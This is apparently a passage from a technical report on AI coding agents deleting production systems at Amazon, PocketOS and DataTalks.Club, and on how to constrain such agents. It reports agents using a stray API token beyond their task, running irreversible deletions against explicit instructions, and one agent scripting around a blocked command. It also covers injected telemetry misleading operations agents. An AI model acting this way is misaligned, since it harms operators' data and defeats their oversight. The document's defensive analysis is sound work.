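In March, a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site revived the dispute. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quoted an internal briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as one factor in a trend of incidents. The article also repeated that AWS had suffered at least two incidents linked to AI coding assistants. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the reference to AI was removed from the note before the meeting.

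Amazon replied that the incidents affected only its shop, not AWS. It said that only one involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer inaccurate advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. These outages were different from those reported in February. A week later, Fortune (2026) still based its account of the December outage on the original report and Amazon's reply to it. None of these March reports contains new evidence about Cost Explorer or the Amazon Q Developer incident.

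Amazon has an internal review of the December outage but hasn't published it. Without the review or the record of commands, nobody outside Amazon can tell what the engineers asked Kiro to do, what exactly it deleted, who had configured the role, or why recovery took so long. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives only an approximate date. Its automatic classification lists AI as the main cause, but the entry is based on press reports and Amazon's rebuttal, so it isn't independent evidence.

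### How an agent inherits its operator's permissions

On AWS, a person or program takes on a role for a limited time. Suppose an engineer at the retailer signs in with a role that can change anything in production. AWS gives her temporary keys, which her computer stores. She starts a coding agent and asks it to repair the order-lookup service. The agent runs as one of her programs, so when it calls AWS's command-line tool, the tool signs the request with her keys.

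When an agent uses an operator's credentials, AWS checks the signature and whether the role permits the action. It doesn't check whether the operator or the agent wrote the command, so a deletion the agent chose looks the same as one the operator typed. The agent also gets permissions the operator has never used and may not know about. According to the employees, Amazon treated its AI tools this way, as an extension of the operator. An agent that finds someone else's credential in a file is a different problem, because nobody meant to give it that access.

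An agent told to use a weaker role can still use a stronger one if it is available. An engineer's computer often holds several sets of AWS credentials, and an agent can name any of them in a command. *HowTo give Kiro safe access to your AWS environment* (2026) therefore recommends a separate configuration containing only the agent's own restricted credentials, so that it can't see the others.

Amazon says that Kiro asks its user before any action by default, but Kiro's *Autopilot* describes a default mode in which the agent edits files and runs commands without asking for approval at each step. According to Kiro's security documentation, commands that Kiro doesn't recognise need approval in every mode, while commands the user has marked as trusted follow their own policy. Kiro's *Managing tool permissions* explains that users of the command-line version can trust one tool or all of them at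 once.

If Kiro worked this way in December, the engineer either approved the deletion when asked or had trusted the relevant command beforehand. Blame depends on which happened. If the engineer read a request to delete a live environment and accepted it, the decisive mistake was the engineer's. If the engineer had already trusted the command, the agent chose the deletion without the engineer seeing it. The senior employee's remark about engineers who didn't intervene suggests the second, but only the command record could confirm it.

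### Why a second person didn't have to approve

The employees said that such changes normally required a second person's approval. They didn't explain why the rule didn't apply in this case.

The rule may cover only one route to production. At the retailer, a colleague has to accept each pull request before Argo CD applies it. If the engineer's role also lets her change the live system directly, she or her agent can do so without opening a pull request for a colleague to approve. Amazon's statement that the engineer had broader permissions than expected fits this explanation.

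Alternatively, a colleague may approve the engineer's access but not what she does with it. For example, he might approve her access to production at 10:00 to fix a fault, and at 10:30 the agent could decide to delete the environment.

A team can also mistake the agent's request to run a command for a second opinion. When an engineer accepts the command, she is the only person who has looked at it, and she is inclined to approve it because she wants the problem to go away.

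Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production. She saw the incident as a question about how much access AWS engineers have, whether or not they use AI.

### The same agent with a narrow role, and a person with the broad one

If Kiro had made the same decision with a role that could not delete the environment, AWS would have refused the request. The original fault would have remained, and the agent might have asked for more access or tried something else, but this deletion would not have happened. The broad role was therefore necessary for the outage, as Amazon says. A narrower role would have prevented the outage only if it blocked this particular deletion. Many deployment roles need permission to delete some resources, because routine updates replace them.

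AWS would have accepted the same command from a person with the same broad role working without an agent, so Amazon is right that a manual action could have caused the outage. Conventional automation can cause outages too. A far larger AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours, and Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

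An engineer could also have deleted the environment, but one who knew that customers were using it would probably have tried a smaller repair first. People do delete live systems, often because they mistake them for test systems.

The chance of such an outage during a repair is a product of three probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it:

$$P(\text{outage}) = P(\text{role allows deletion}) \times P(\text{operator chooses it}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it})$$

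Suppose the role allows deletion in one repair out of ten, and someone stops half of the deletion commands. If a person chooses deletion in one of every 1,000 repairs where the role allows it, there is one outage per 20,000 repairs. If an agent chooses it in one of every 100, there is one per 2,000. A narrow role that ruled out deletion would prevent these outages, but wherever the role stayed broad, the agent would still cause them ten times as often as the person.

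Amazon's claim of coincidence implies that agents choose badly no more often than people do. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more frequent mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no counts. The employees' two incidents don't show that agents choose badly more often, either. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tools used that widely will be involved in many outages. If agents made 40% of production changes and were as reliable as people, they would still be involved in about 40% of the outages those changes caused. A fair comparison would need failures per change for agents and people, on tasks of similar difficulty.

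Amazon's account explains why AWS carried out the command, but not why anyone or anything tried to delete a live environment. The phrase "user error" is also ambiguous, because the person who configured the role may not have been the engineer who ran Kiro. The employees' account explains where the command came from, but omits the instructions Kiro received and the fault it was trying to repair, so it is hard to judge how bad the agent's decision was. If the employees are right about the deletion, the outage had at least two causes, the agent's poor choice and a role that allowed it, and Amazon's statement that AI was not the cause is too strong.

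### Peer review for production access

After the outage, Amazon introduced staff training and what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* argues that adding safeguards only after the outage fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. The peer review rule suggests that Amazon saw a gap in its procedures as well as one engineer's error, but it doesn't show that the agent was at fault, because a second reviewer would also catch a person's mistakes.

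Whether the rule would have prevented the outage depends on what the reviewer approves. Quinn takes the rule to cover production changes generated by AI. A colleague who saw a command to delete the live Cost Explorer environment would very probably have refused or at least asked why. Amazon's wording, however, refers to access. A colleague who approves access might notice that the role is too broad, but can't object to a deletion the agent hasn't yet proposed.

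The systems also have to enforce the review. According to the employees, AWS engineers normally needed a second approval before December, but that requirement didn't apply in these cases. A new rule would fail in the same way if some roles could still change production without approval.

Reviewers may also be short of time or attention. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code. Although 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. Quinn notes that peer review needs experienced people, and that Amazon has been laying off thousands. A hurried reviewer would have had little reason to refuse a request for two hours of production access to repair a fault in Cost Explorer.

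## Production data deleted at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club

In two cases from early 2026, a coding agent deleted a production database and made its backups disappear, whereas neither account of Amazon's Cost Explorer outage mentions lost data. PocketOS and DataTalks.Club are both small, and their founders published detailed accounts, so the steps are much clearer than in Amazon's case. At PocketOS, the agent used a credential that nobody had meant to give it. At DataTalks.Club, the founder was watching and went along with the command that deleted the database.

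### A staging task that reached production

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database on Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. The agent found that a credential didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a disk that Railway keeps for a service.

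To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a string of characters that lets a program act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single deletion request. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. This also deleted the backups because, as Crane understood Railway's documentation, Railway stored them in the same volume. The newest backup he could still use was three months old.

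The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had records of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

The deletion took place on Friday 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database. Crane, writing on Saturday 25 April, says it happened "yesterday afternoon" and calls 23 April the day before it. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) wrongly gives the date as "Friday, April 25, 2026".

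### The agent's written "confession"

Crane then asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane presents the reply as the agent "on the record", and many news reports repeated it as an admission.

The agent's reply isn't good evidence of why it acted. A language model generates an answer by continuing the conversation, which by then included its instructions, the commands it had run and the customer's angry messages. It can repeat the commands accurately because they are in that text, but it has no separate record of what led it to choose them. It would probably have produced a plausible apology whatever the cause.

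Some of the statements could be checked against the session log, which would show whether the agent looked up the volume's environment or opened Railway's documentation before sending the request. No log entry could confirm the claim that the agent "guessed". Crane's post contains the deletion command and the reply, but not the full log.

In the reply, the agent also claims to have broken a rule that doesn't cover the deletion. The quoted rule forbids destructive git commands, which act on a code repository, unless the user asks for them, and deleting a Railway volume isn't a git command. Cyber Security News reported a broader, explicit instruction against running any destructive command without the user's approval, which PocketOS may have had among its other project instructions. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the token system and the API have to enforce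 the limits.

### What the token allowed

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses customers use to reach a service. He says that every Railway token gives full control, and that Railway never warned him this one could also delete volumes.

In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says narrower tokens were available. An account token covers everything in a customer's account, a workspace token covers one workspace, and a project token covers one project and can be limited to a single environment. OAuth, a system for logging in through other applications, lets a user grant more specific permissions. Crane's token had account scope, the widest. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave the token more access than the work needed.

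So Crane was wrong that all tokens are equally powerful, but his main complaint still holds. Workspace and project tokens limit where a program can act, but not what it can do there. If the domains belonged to the production service, even the narrowest project token for managing them would have had to cover production. Nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that such a token would have prevented the program from deleting a volume there. A token limited to staging would have prevented it, but couldn't have been used to manage production domains.

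### A delay in the dashboard but not in the API

Railway already guarded against this kind of mistake by waiting 48 hours before destroying the data when a customer deleted a volume through the dashboard. The older API call that the agent used skipped this delay. Abdelwahab had previously published a simplified version of the program that implements the delay, which calculates a deletion time and marks the volume as scheduled for deletion.

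Railway's support staff knew that deletion worked differently through the API and the dashboard. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer who was trying to fix a fault used the same call to delete one of two conflicting volumes and picked the wrong one. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer asks whether any snapshot or backup survives. A Railway employee answers that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applies only to the dashboard. The customer doesn't say whether a person or an agent sent the request.

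After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. Support threads from August 2026 show the new rule in use. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted* (meirelon), a customer kept repeating a deletion because the volume was still visible, until Railway explained that the deletion would take effect after 48 hours and that a restoration link had been emailed. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), Railway says that nobody, including its own staff, can shorten the delay. This makes the delay more useful against an agent, which might otherwise try to remove it.

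The delay still protects data only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane noticed within minutes. But if an agent worked at six on a Friday evening and deleted a volume that a company used only for its monthly accounts, the data would be gone by six on Sunday evening, before anyone was back at work. The emailed link helps only if somebody reads that mailbox over the weekend.

### How much PocketOS got back

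Crane wrote in his Saturday post that PocketOS had restored the three-month-old backup, with large gaps, and that Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Many later accounts don't cover what happened after that. For example, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident tracker, reports "significant data loss".

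Railway recovered the database soon afterwards. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data", and Crane confirmed the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Crane's post about the recovery and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". PocketOS probably lost little or no data permanently, although only the two companies involved have said so.

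Railway keeps what it calls disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer sets up backups of their own. Abdelwahab says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but doesn't say which copy Railway used for the recovery.

Crane says Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Crane had tagged the chief executive on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but the 30 minutes don't include the wait from Friday afternoon to Sunday. A backup that only the provider can see is worth having, but a customer can't plan around it. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April had asked for such a copy and was told the deletion was permanent.

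### What a Terraform state file records

The deletion at DataTalks.Club began with a missing Terraform state file. This file records which real resource each description refers to, and Terraform needs that record to bring cloud resources into line with their descriptions. For example, the state file might link a database called "orders" in the retailer's files to the running database that AWS identifies as db-4471.

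Before changing anything, an engineer normally runs the command `terraform plan`, which compares the written descriptions with the resources in the state file and lists the changes needed. `terraform apply` carries out those changes. `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the state file. The results depend on which state file Terraform reads:

| State file | What `terraform plan` proposes | What `terraform destroy` deletes |
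|---|---|---|
| The correct one | Changes that bring the live system into line with its description | Everything the project runs |
| None | A second copy of everything | Nothing, because no resources are on record |
| One from another project | Deleting that project's resources, because the current files don't describe them | That project's live resources |

If the state file is missing, Terraform tries to build a new database even though a live one already exists. The account may then contain two sets of similar resources, and someone has to work out which set to remove. If the file belongs to another system, Terraform treats that system's resources as ones it manages and can delete. It doesn't check whether customers are using a database before deleting it.

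### How the wrong state file got into the folder

DataTalks.Club runs online courses in data engineering and related subjects. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, who writes as alexeyondata, published a timeline of the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He later told more of the story in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a Rootly interview.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to help move a new project's website to AWS. He wanted the site to share a private network with the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep the projects separate, but he added the new site to the existing Terraform project. That project already used a single state file for the development and production versions of the course platform.

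At about 10 p.m. on Thursday 26 February, the agent ran `terraform plan` on Grigorev's new laptop. The plan proposed about a hundred new resources instead of the five or six he expected, because the state file was still on his old computer. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the agent was already creating the resources by the time he noticed the number. He stopped it partway through.

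He then asked the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. In the interview, he says he told it explicitly not to touch production and to show him the list first. The agent began deleting resources one at a time with AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, Grigorev archived the Terraform folder on his old computer, copied it to the laptop and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of resources.

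The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, which replaced the new state file with the one for the live course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. When some of the duplicates proved hard to delete, the agent suggested `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to finish. By about eleven, the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the course platform were gone. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

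### What Grigorev approved

Grigorev wrote in his post that the suggestion looked logical and that he didn't stop the agent. In the interview, he recalled thinking "let's nuke it". He had turned off the permission prompts, so the agent didn't need his approval.

Grigorev had agreed to remove the duplicates, and before the swap `terraform destroy` would have done roughly that, because the laptop's state file recorded only what Terraform had just created. After the swap, the same command applied to production. To know what he was approving, he would have had to read the list of resources to be destroyed. `terraform destroy` normally prints this list and waits for the user to type "yes", but his timeline says the command ran with automatic approval, which skips the confirmation.

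Fortune attributes the deletion to a set-up mistake on the new laptop. The missing file led to the duplicates that needed cleaning up, but it couldn't have caused the deletion on its own, because `terraform destroy` deletes nothing when the state file is empty. The deletion also depended on unpacking the archive and deciding to use a much less selective tool.

Grigorev blames himself, not Claude. He could have prevented the loss, since he gave the agent too much freedom and ignored good advice, but the agent also chose badly. It unpacked the production state file into that folder and then ran the command, after he had told it to leave production alone. Grigorev says he would never have done this by hand, because he knows what the command does.

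### How the course data came back

Grigorev wasn't worried at first because AWS backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. Then he found that the backups had disappeared with the database. AWS's event list showed that the latest backup had been made, but he couldn't open it. AWS support later explained that the deletion request covered everything.

He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. AWS found a snapshot that wasn't visible in his account and spent the next day making it available again. The platform was back about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows of course answers.

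If AWS restored the two o'clock backup, any homework students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion would be missing. Grigorev mentions no such gap and says everything was back to normal. If AWS had found nothing, he would have tried to rebuild the current course from other sources, but the records of earlier courses would have been lost for good.

He now keeps backups in separate storage, where neither Terraform nor deleting the database can affect them. The storage keeps old versions of files, so deleting a file doesn't immediately destroy its contents. Every night, a small program creates a new database from the latest backup and runs a simple query on it. This confirms that the backup can be restored and leaves him with a recent copy that he can start if production fails. A backup that nobody has restored may be incomplete or, as in this case, inaccessible.

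### Stopping the deletion or limiting the loss

Some controls would have prevented these deletions, while others would only have made recovery easier:

| Control | PocketOS | DataTalks.Club |
|---|---|---|
| **Could have stopped the deletion** | | |
| Credentials without permission to delete production data | Yes, if the agent could find no stronger token | Yes, if the agent could still delete the duplicates |
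| A separate account for production | Yes, if no file within the agent's reach held a production token | Yes, if the agent had no login for that account |
| Confirmation from a person outside the agent's session | Yes, if the request showed that the volume was in production | Only if Grigorev read the list of resources |
| Deletion protection on the database | Yes, if Railway had offered it and the token couldn't switch it off | Yes, until somebody switched it off |
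| A shared state file in online storage | Not relevant | Yes, because there would have been no duplicates to clean up |
| **Would only have limited the loss** | | |
| Delayed deletion | The service would still have failed, but Crane could have restored the data himself | The same for Grigorev |
| Separate backups | PocketOS would have lost only the changes since the last backup | DataTalks.Club likewise |
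| Regular restore tests | Crane would probably have learned sooner what he could recover | Grigorev would have had a spare copy ready |

Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. Terraform now rejects any plan that would destroy the protected database, so the whole command fails. AWS's setting protects the database but not the load balancers and other parts around it. With only AWS's setting, the course platform might still have gone down that night, but its data would have survived. An agent with Grigorev's permissions could still turn both settings off, since, as he points out, anyone with enough access can do so from the command line.

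He also doubts that blocking particular commands is enough. He describes a post about OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which was blocked from running a deletion command and wrote a Python script to delete the files instead. The story is second-hand, but the PocketOS agent similarly went looking for a token when it needed one. Restricted credentials therefore protect a company only if the agent can't read stronger ones, such as old tokens in forgotten files.

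Grigorev would prefer an agent that can reach only the development system, but he kept development and production in one AWS account because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person. He moved the new project into its own Terraform project and, according to his post, stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. He now generates a plan, reads it and runs the commands himself. This would have prevented the February deletion if he had read the plan carefully, but he loses some of the time the agent saved him.

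These controls are still needed with better models. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian news report from July, reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and deleted it. Backups saved only part of the data.

### Cyera's count of 188 damage cases

Cyera, a company that sells data and AI security products, has tried to count such incidents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) report 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which AI systems directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker. They collected 7,246 public records from incident databases, AI safety research, the security press and discussions among practitioners. They used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, select relevant cases and group them, then reviewed the results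 by hand. This left 344 verified cases, including the 188.

The published category counts don't add up to either total. Halamish and Tokarev list 59 cases of weak access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, for a total of 218. The 137 include 65 deletions, 30 disruptions to services or physical systems, 23 cases of silently corrupted data or results and 19 of financial harm. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but they don't explain the difference in their report.

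The individual cases also need to be read with care. A month after Railway and Crane had reported that the data was recovered, Halamish and Tokarev wrote that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data. They present the employees' version of the Cost Explorer outage as fact and leave out Amazon's denial. Their examples of harm to organisations include an agent that erased most of a user's Windows drive and one that moved another user's money between two cryptocurrency wallets. It isn't clear that either case damaged a company's production systems, though both may well be real failures.

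Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp rise from December. They attribute the rise to the spread of coding agents, which is plausible, but more press attention or a greater willingness to report incidents could also explain it. A later version of the text, Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, acknowledges that the collection favours public, dramatic incidents and probably misses many that leave no trace.

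The count therefore doesn't measure how often agents cause damage. To calculate a rate, Cyera would also need the number of tasks that agents completed without incident, which nobody has published. If 65 deletions came from 65,000 tasks with access to production, the risk would be one in a thousand, but it would be one in a million if they came from 65 million tasks.

Cyera also claims that requiring explicit approval for irreversible actions would cover most of the 65 deletions. It would probably have helped PocketOS, where nobody knew the agent was about to delete anything. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev saw the proposal to run `terraform destroy` and thought it made sense, so a request for approval would have helped only if it had made him check what the command would delete.

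## Four controls on an agent: approved paths, policy checks, recovery and human review

In a January forecast, CNCF (2026) sorts controls into four kinds and predicts how much of each kind agents will take over. Controls like these could have helped PocketOS and DataTalks.Club.

| Control | What it is | What agents would do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden paths | Approved templates for common requests | Turn a plain-language request into working infrastructure, remove unused resources, improve the templates | Choosing the templates and checking their quality |
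| Guardrails | Hard limits, such as a ban on publicly readable storage | Turn compliance standards into rules, enforce them, reverse unauthorised changes, write the audit reports | Approving the limits within which agents may add emergency rules |
| Safety nets | Monitoring, rollbacks and backups | Predict failures, find their causes and repair them | Setting tolerances and handling new, complex failures |
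| Manual review | Human judgement on high-risk, complex or expensive decisions | Prepare a risk score and a recommendation | The decision |

The forecast is based on conversations with platform teams at large companies and includes no test data. Its conclusion recommends full autonomy for the first three controls, which goes well beyond the evidence on repairs, because even in its best result on SREGym, STRATUS left about a fifth of the problems unrepaired.

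The plan also lets agents write the rules, enforce them and report on compliance. If an agent misreads a security standard, it will write the wrong rule and then accurately report that everything complies with it. The retailer would need someone else to check the rule against the standard. Similarly, the risk score for a manual review is worth little if it comes from the agent that proposed the change.

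### Rules in the instructions and rules in the cluster

A rule such as "never run the assistant with fewer than eight copies" can be written in the agent's instructions or enforced by a check in the cluster's software. If the rule is only in the instructions and applies to 200 decisions a day, an agent that follows it 99.9% of the time will break it about once every five days. If the check is in the cluster, the API server rejects any request for fewer than eight copies, however the agent arrived at it.

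Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, argues that the model is not a security boundary, and designs every control to work even if an attacker has completely taken over the agent. The paper reports no measurements of the proposed design, but many of the design's components are standard Kubernetes features with well-documented behaviour.

Instructions still suit rules that need judgement better, such as "choose the smallest repair that could work". A cluster policy compares fields in a structured request and gives the same answer every time. According to *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), no equivalent policy language exists for prompts and other plain text. Current systems use language models to judge them instead, which makes enforcement less certain. Instructions also save time, because an agent told that the minimum is eight won't keep requesting six.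 A limit that would cause serious harm if broken should be in both the instructions and the cluster policy.

### One request to resize the assistant

At noon the retailer sends a discount code to half a million customers, and the assistant grows from 8 copies to 16. By three o'clock the number of messages has halved, so an agent submits a request to reduce the assistant to 10 copies. This is a mistake because the remaining customers are sending long complaints, so the total work has hardly fallen.

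For this service, the team has turned off the autoscaler and left the number of copies out of the repository that Argo CD reads, so neither will overwrite the agent's change. The request goes through seven steps:

| Step | What happens | A request that would fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Approved template | The agent fills in the service, the number of copies and the reason | Two GPUs per copy, because the form has no field for that |
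| Short-lived identity | A tool sends the request with a token that expires after a few minutes | The same request sent an hour later with a copied token |
| Kubernetes role | The API server checks for permission to resize this deployment | Resizing the checkout service, or deleting the assistant |
| Dry run | The API server tests the change without saving it | A change based on an old version of the deployment that an engineer has since edited |
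| Admission policy | The API server compares the new number with fixed limits | No copies at all, or 200 |
| Staged rollout | A program removes two copies at a time and watches response times | The reduction to 10, which the program halts at 12 |
| Audit record | The tool records the request, the reason and the result | A request that names no alert or person as its origin |

**Identity.** Kubernetes' *Authenticating* explains that programs sign in to Kubernetes through service accounts, each of which belongs to one namespace. Podala Narasimha gives every agent its own account, with short-lived tokens that work for only one recipient. The token that PocketOS's agent found in an unrelated file would probably have expired long before then if it had been short-lived. In Podala Narasimha's design, a tool server holds the credentials for changing the cluster, and the agent has no network route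 to the API server. When the agent acts for a person, both must have permission. Otherwise an employee who isn't allowed to resize the assistant could ask the agent to do it.

**Role.** According to Kubernetes, an administrator can limit a role to one part of one named object. The retailer can therefore limit its agent's role to the assistant's number of copies, with no access to the container image or the security settings. Ready-made roles are much broader. The default "edit" role, for example, lets its holder read stored passwords and run pods under any service account in the namespace. A wildcard in a role also grants access to types of resource that don't exist yet. DevOpsCube notes that read requests bypass the admission policy, so the role also has to limit what the agent can read.

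In a **dry run**, the API server runs its normal checks and returns the object it would have saved. Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real change, so the tool server has to perform it for a read-only agent. A dry run also ends before the scheduler places any pods, so if the agent had asked for 20 copies, the dry run could have succeeded even with no GPU free for them.

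**Admission policy.** An admission policy is a rule that the API server applies to a change before saving it. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* gives the example `object.spec.replicas <= 5`, which limits a deployment to five copies. If a request exceeds the limit, the error message includes the expression that failed. The retailer's rule could be

`object.spec.replicas >= 8 && object.spec.replicas <= 20`

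The limits can differ between environments. In another of Kubernetes' examples, a deployment can have up to 3 copies in testing and 100 elsewhere. Podala Narasimha writes a policy for agents' accounts that forbids deleting a workload or scaling it to zero. The API server enforces the policy, so it applies even if someone steals the agent's token and bypasses the tool server.

An administrator also has to decide what happens when the rule causes an error. By default the API server rejects the request, which is safer but can block an urgent repair. This was a bigger problem when every custom check ran as a separate program. Kubernetes (2022) warned that if such a program timed out, the cluster's control plane could become unavailable. Partly for this reason, it introduced rules that run inside the API server. Kubernetes' *KEP-3716* describes a "breakglass" permission that exempts trusted users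 from a policy. The retailer could give this permission to the on-call engineer, but never to the agent.

### A staged rollout with a stop condition

The request for 10 copies passes every check before the rollout because 10 is between 8 and 20 and the agent has permission to resize the assistant. Finding the mistake requires measuring what happens as the copies are removed. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) put an agent's changes through policy checks and tests of properties that must always hold, then through a canary rollout with rollback triggers.

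Suppose the 16 copies are busy 60% of the time, so they do the work of 9.6 fully busy copies. An answer takes half a second of work. If each copy behaves like the simple queue used earlier for the autoscaler, the average response time in seconds with $n$ copies is

$$T(n) = \frac{0.5}{1 - 9.6/n}$$

| Copies | Load on each | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 60% | 1.25 s |
| 14 | 69% | 1.6 s |
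| 12 | 80% | 2.5 s |
| 10 | 96% | 12.5 s |

The rollout program removes two copies at a time, pauses, and measures how long customers wait. It stops if the average exceeds two seconds. This happens at 12 copies, so the program returns to 14 and reports the failure. If the agent had gone straight to 10, customers would have waited ten times as long as before.

The length of the wait matters because a queue takes time to build up. After only thirty seconds, the program might measure a normal response time at 12 copies and continue to 10. Returning to 14 also takes time if the removed copies have to load their model weights again. The program can avoid this delay by first diverting customers from two copies and shutting them down only once the measurement is good. The two idle copies cost money for a few more minutes, but the program can undo the step almost immediately.

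The rollout program should be ordinary software, not the agent that made the request. An agent that has inferred a drop in traffic may dismiss a slow response as a brief disturbance, whereas the program only compares the response time with the two-second limit.

The audit record lets an engineer find out afterwards why the agent misjudged the load. Podala Narasimha proposes linking the original request, model calls, tool calls, the change in the cluster and any approval in a single trace. If the agent has a separate account, the cluster's log also shows which actions were the agent's and which were the operator's. The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete either record.

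### Text written by outsiders

Tickets and error messages, like logs, can contain text from outsiders that an agent mistakes for instructions. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which misleading telemetry led operations agents to compromise their own clusters. Filtering the telemetry by its structure blocked these attacks without hurting the agents' normal performance.

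Such a filter is practical because most telemetry follows predictable patterns. Many fields contain a number, a time or the name of a known service, which the retailer can check against a list or a format. A few fields contain customers' own words, and the retailer can replace these with a neutral label before the agent reads the data. This works less well for support tickets, which are mostly free text that the agent may need.

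The retailer can separate reading tickets from proposing repairs. One agent reads the ticket but has no tools that can change anything. It returns a short form with the affected service, a suspected cause from a fixed list and links to the evidence. A second agent or program sees only the form and can propose a repair. Misleading text in a ticket could still make the first agent choose the wrong cause, but it couldn't pass a new instruction to the second. Bilal and colleagues also separate proposing a change from executing it, so a system may write a change request without being able to apply the change.

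Limiting the agent's tools reduces the harm if the text misleads it. Podala Narasimha uses an established rule of thumb that serious harm usually requires three things in one session: untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send information out or change something. An agent that investigates failures must read untrusted input, so the retailer should restrict the other two. It can withhold stored passwords and customer records from the agent and block all network connections except those to the model and the tool server.

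A separate check of each proposed action adds protection because it doesn't depend on the agent's reasoning. *AgentGuard* (2026) puts a control server between an agent and its tools. The server compares every call with a policy, whose rules can depend on the agent's identity, the details of the call and earlier events in the session. The retailer could use such a policy to require a person's approval for any change once the agent has read a customer's ticket. The check should use data that the ticket's author can't write to. If the check is done by another language model that reads the same ticket, the text may mislead both models.

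### Errors that no rule anticipates

A policy stops only the errors its author thought of, and even a simple policy can have a gap. Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* shows how to require at least two copies of every deployment, then includes an exercise in which the reader scales a deployment to zero. The rule covers "deployments", but the scaling command uses a separate part of the API called "deployments/scale". According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, rules for a resource don't automatically cover such parts, and a bug report in Kubernetes' issue tracker describes the same problem. The command should therefore succeed and remove every copy.

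Podala Narasimha's policy names both parts of the API, so it doesn't have this gap. But it forbids only zero copies, so an agent could still reduce the assistant from 16 copies to one. It also applies only to agents' accounts. When it blocks a deletion, the agent gets an error message with an instruction to open a pull request instead. If a colleague accepts that pull request, Argo CD deletes the workload under its own account, which the policy doesn't cover. Similarly, an agent with permission to change an autoscaler could lower the maximum number of copies, and the autoscaler would then remove copies under its own account.

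The retailer can close these gaps by applying the minimum of eight to every account, with the breakglass exemption for emergencies. Other gaps will remain, so it also needs controls that don't depend on predicting a particular mistake. One is a narrow role, which allows only the actions it lists. Another is a cap on total resources. Kyverno's *Kubernetes Admission Controllers* describes Kubernetes' built-in resource quota, which limits how much a namespace can request. A GPU quota would limit how many GPUs an agent could request if it kept starting new jobs, whatever the cause.

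Stop conditions help for a similar reason. Nobody at the retailer had written a rule about misreading message counts, but the rollout program caught the mistake because response times rose. It would have missed a change that made the assistant answer quickly but incorrectly, because it measured only speed.

A policy can also enforce part of the rollout by comparing the old and new numbers of copies and rejecting any reduction of more than two, even if the caller bypasses the rollout program. However, it evaluates each request separately, so three requests sent within a second, each removing two copies, would all pass and take the assistant from 16 copies to 10. Something else has to limit how often the agent may act.

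### Approving each change or supervising the process

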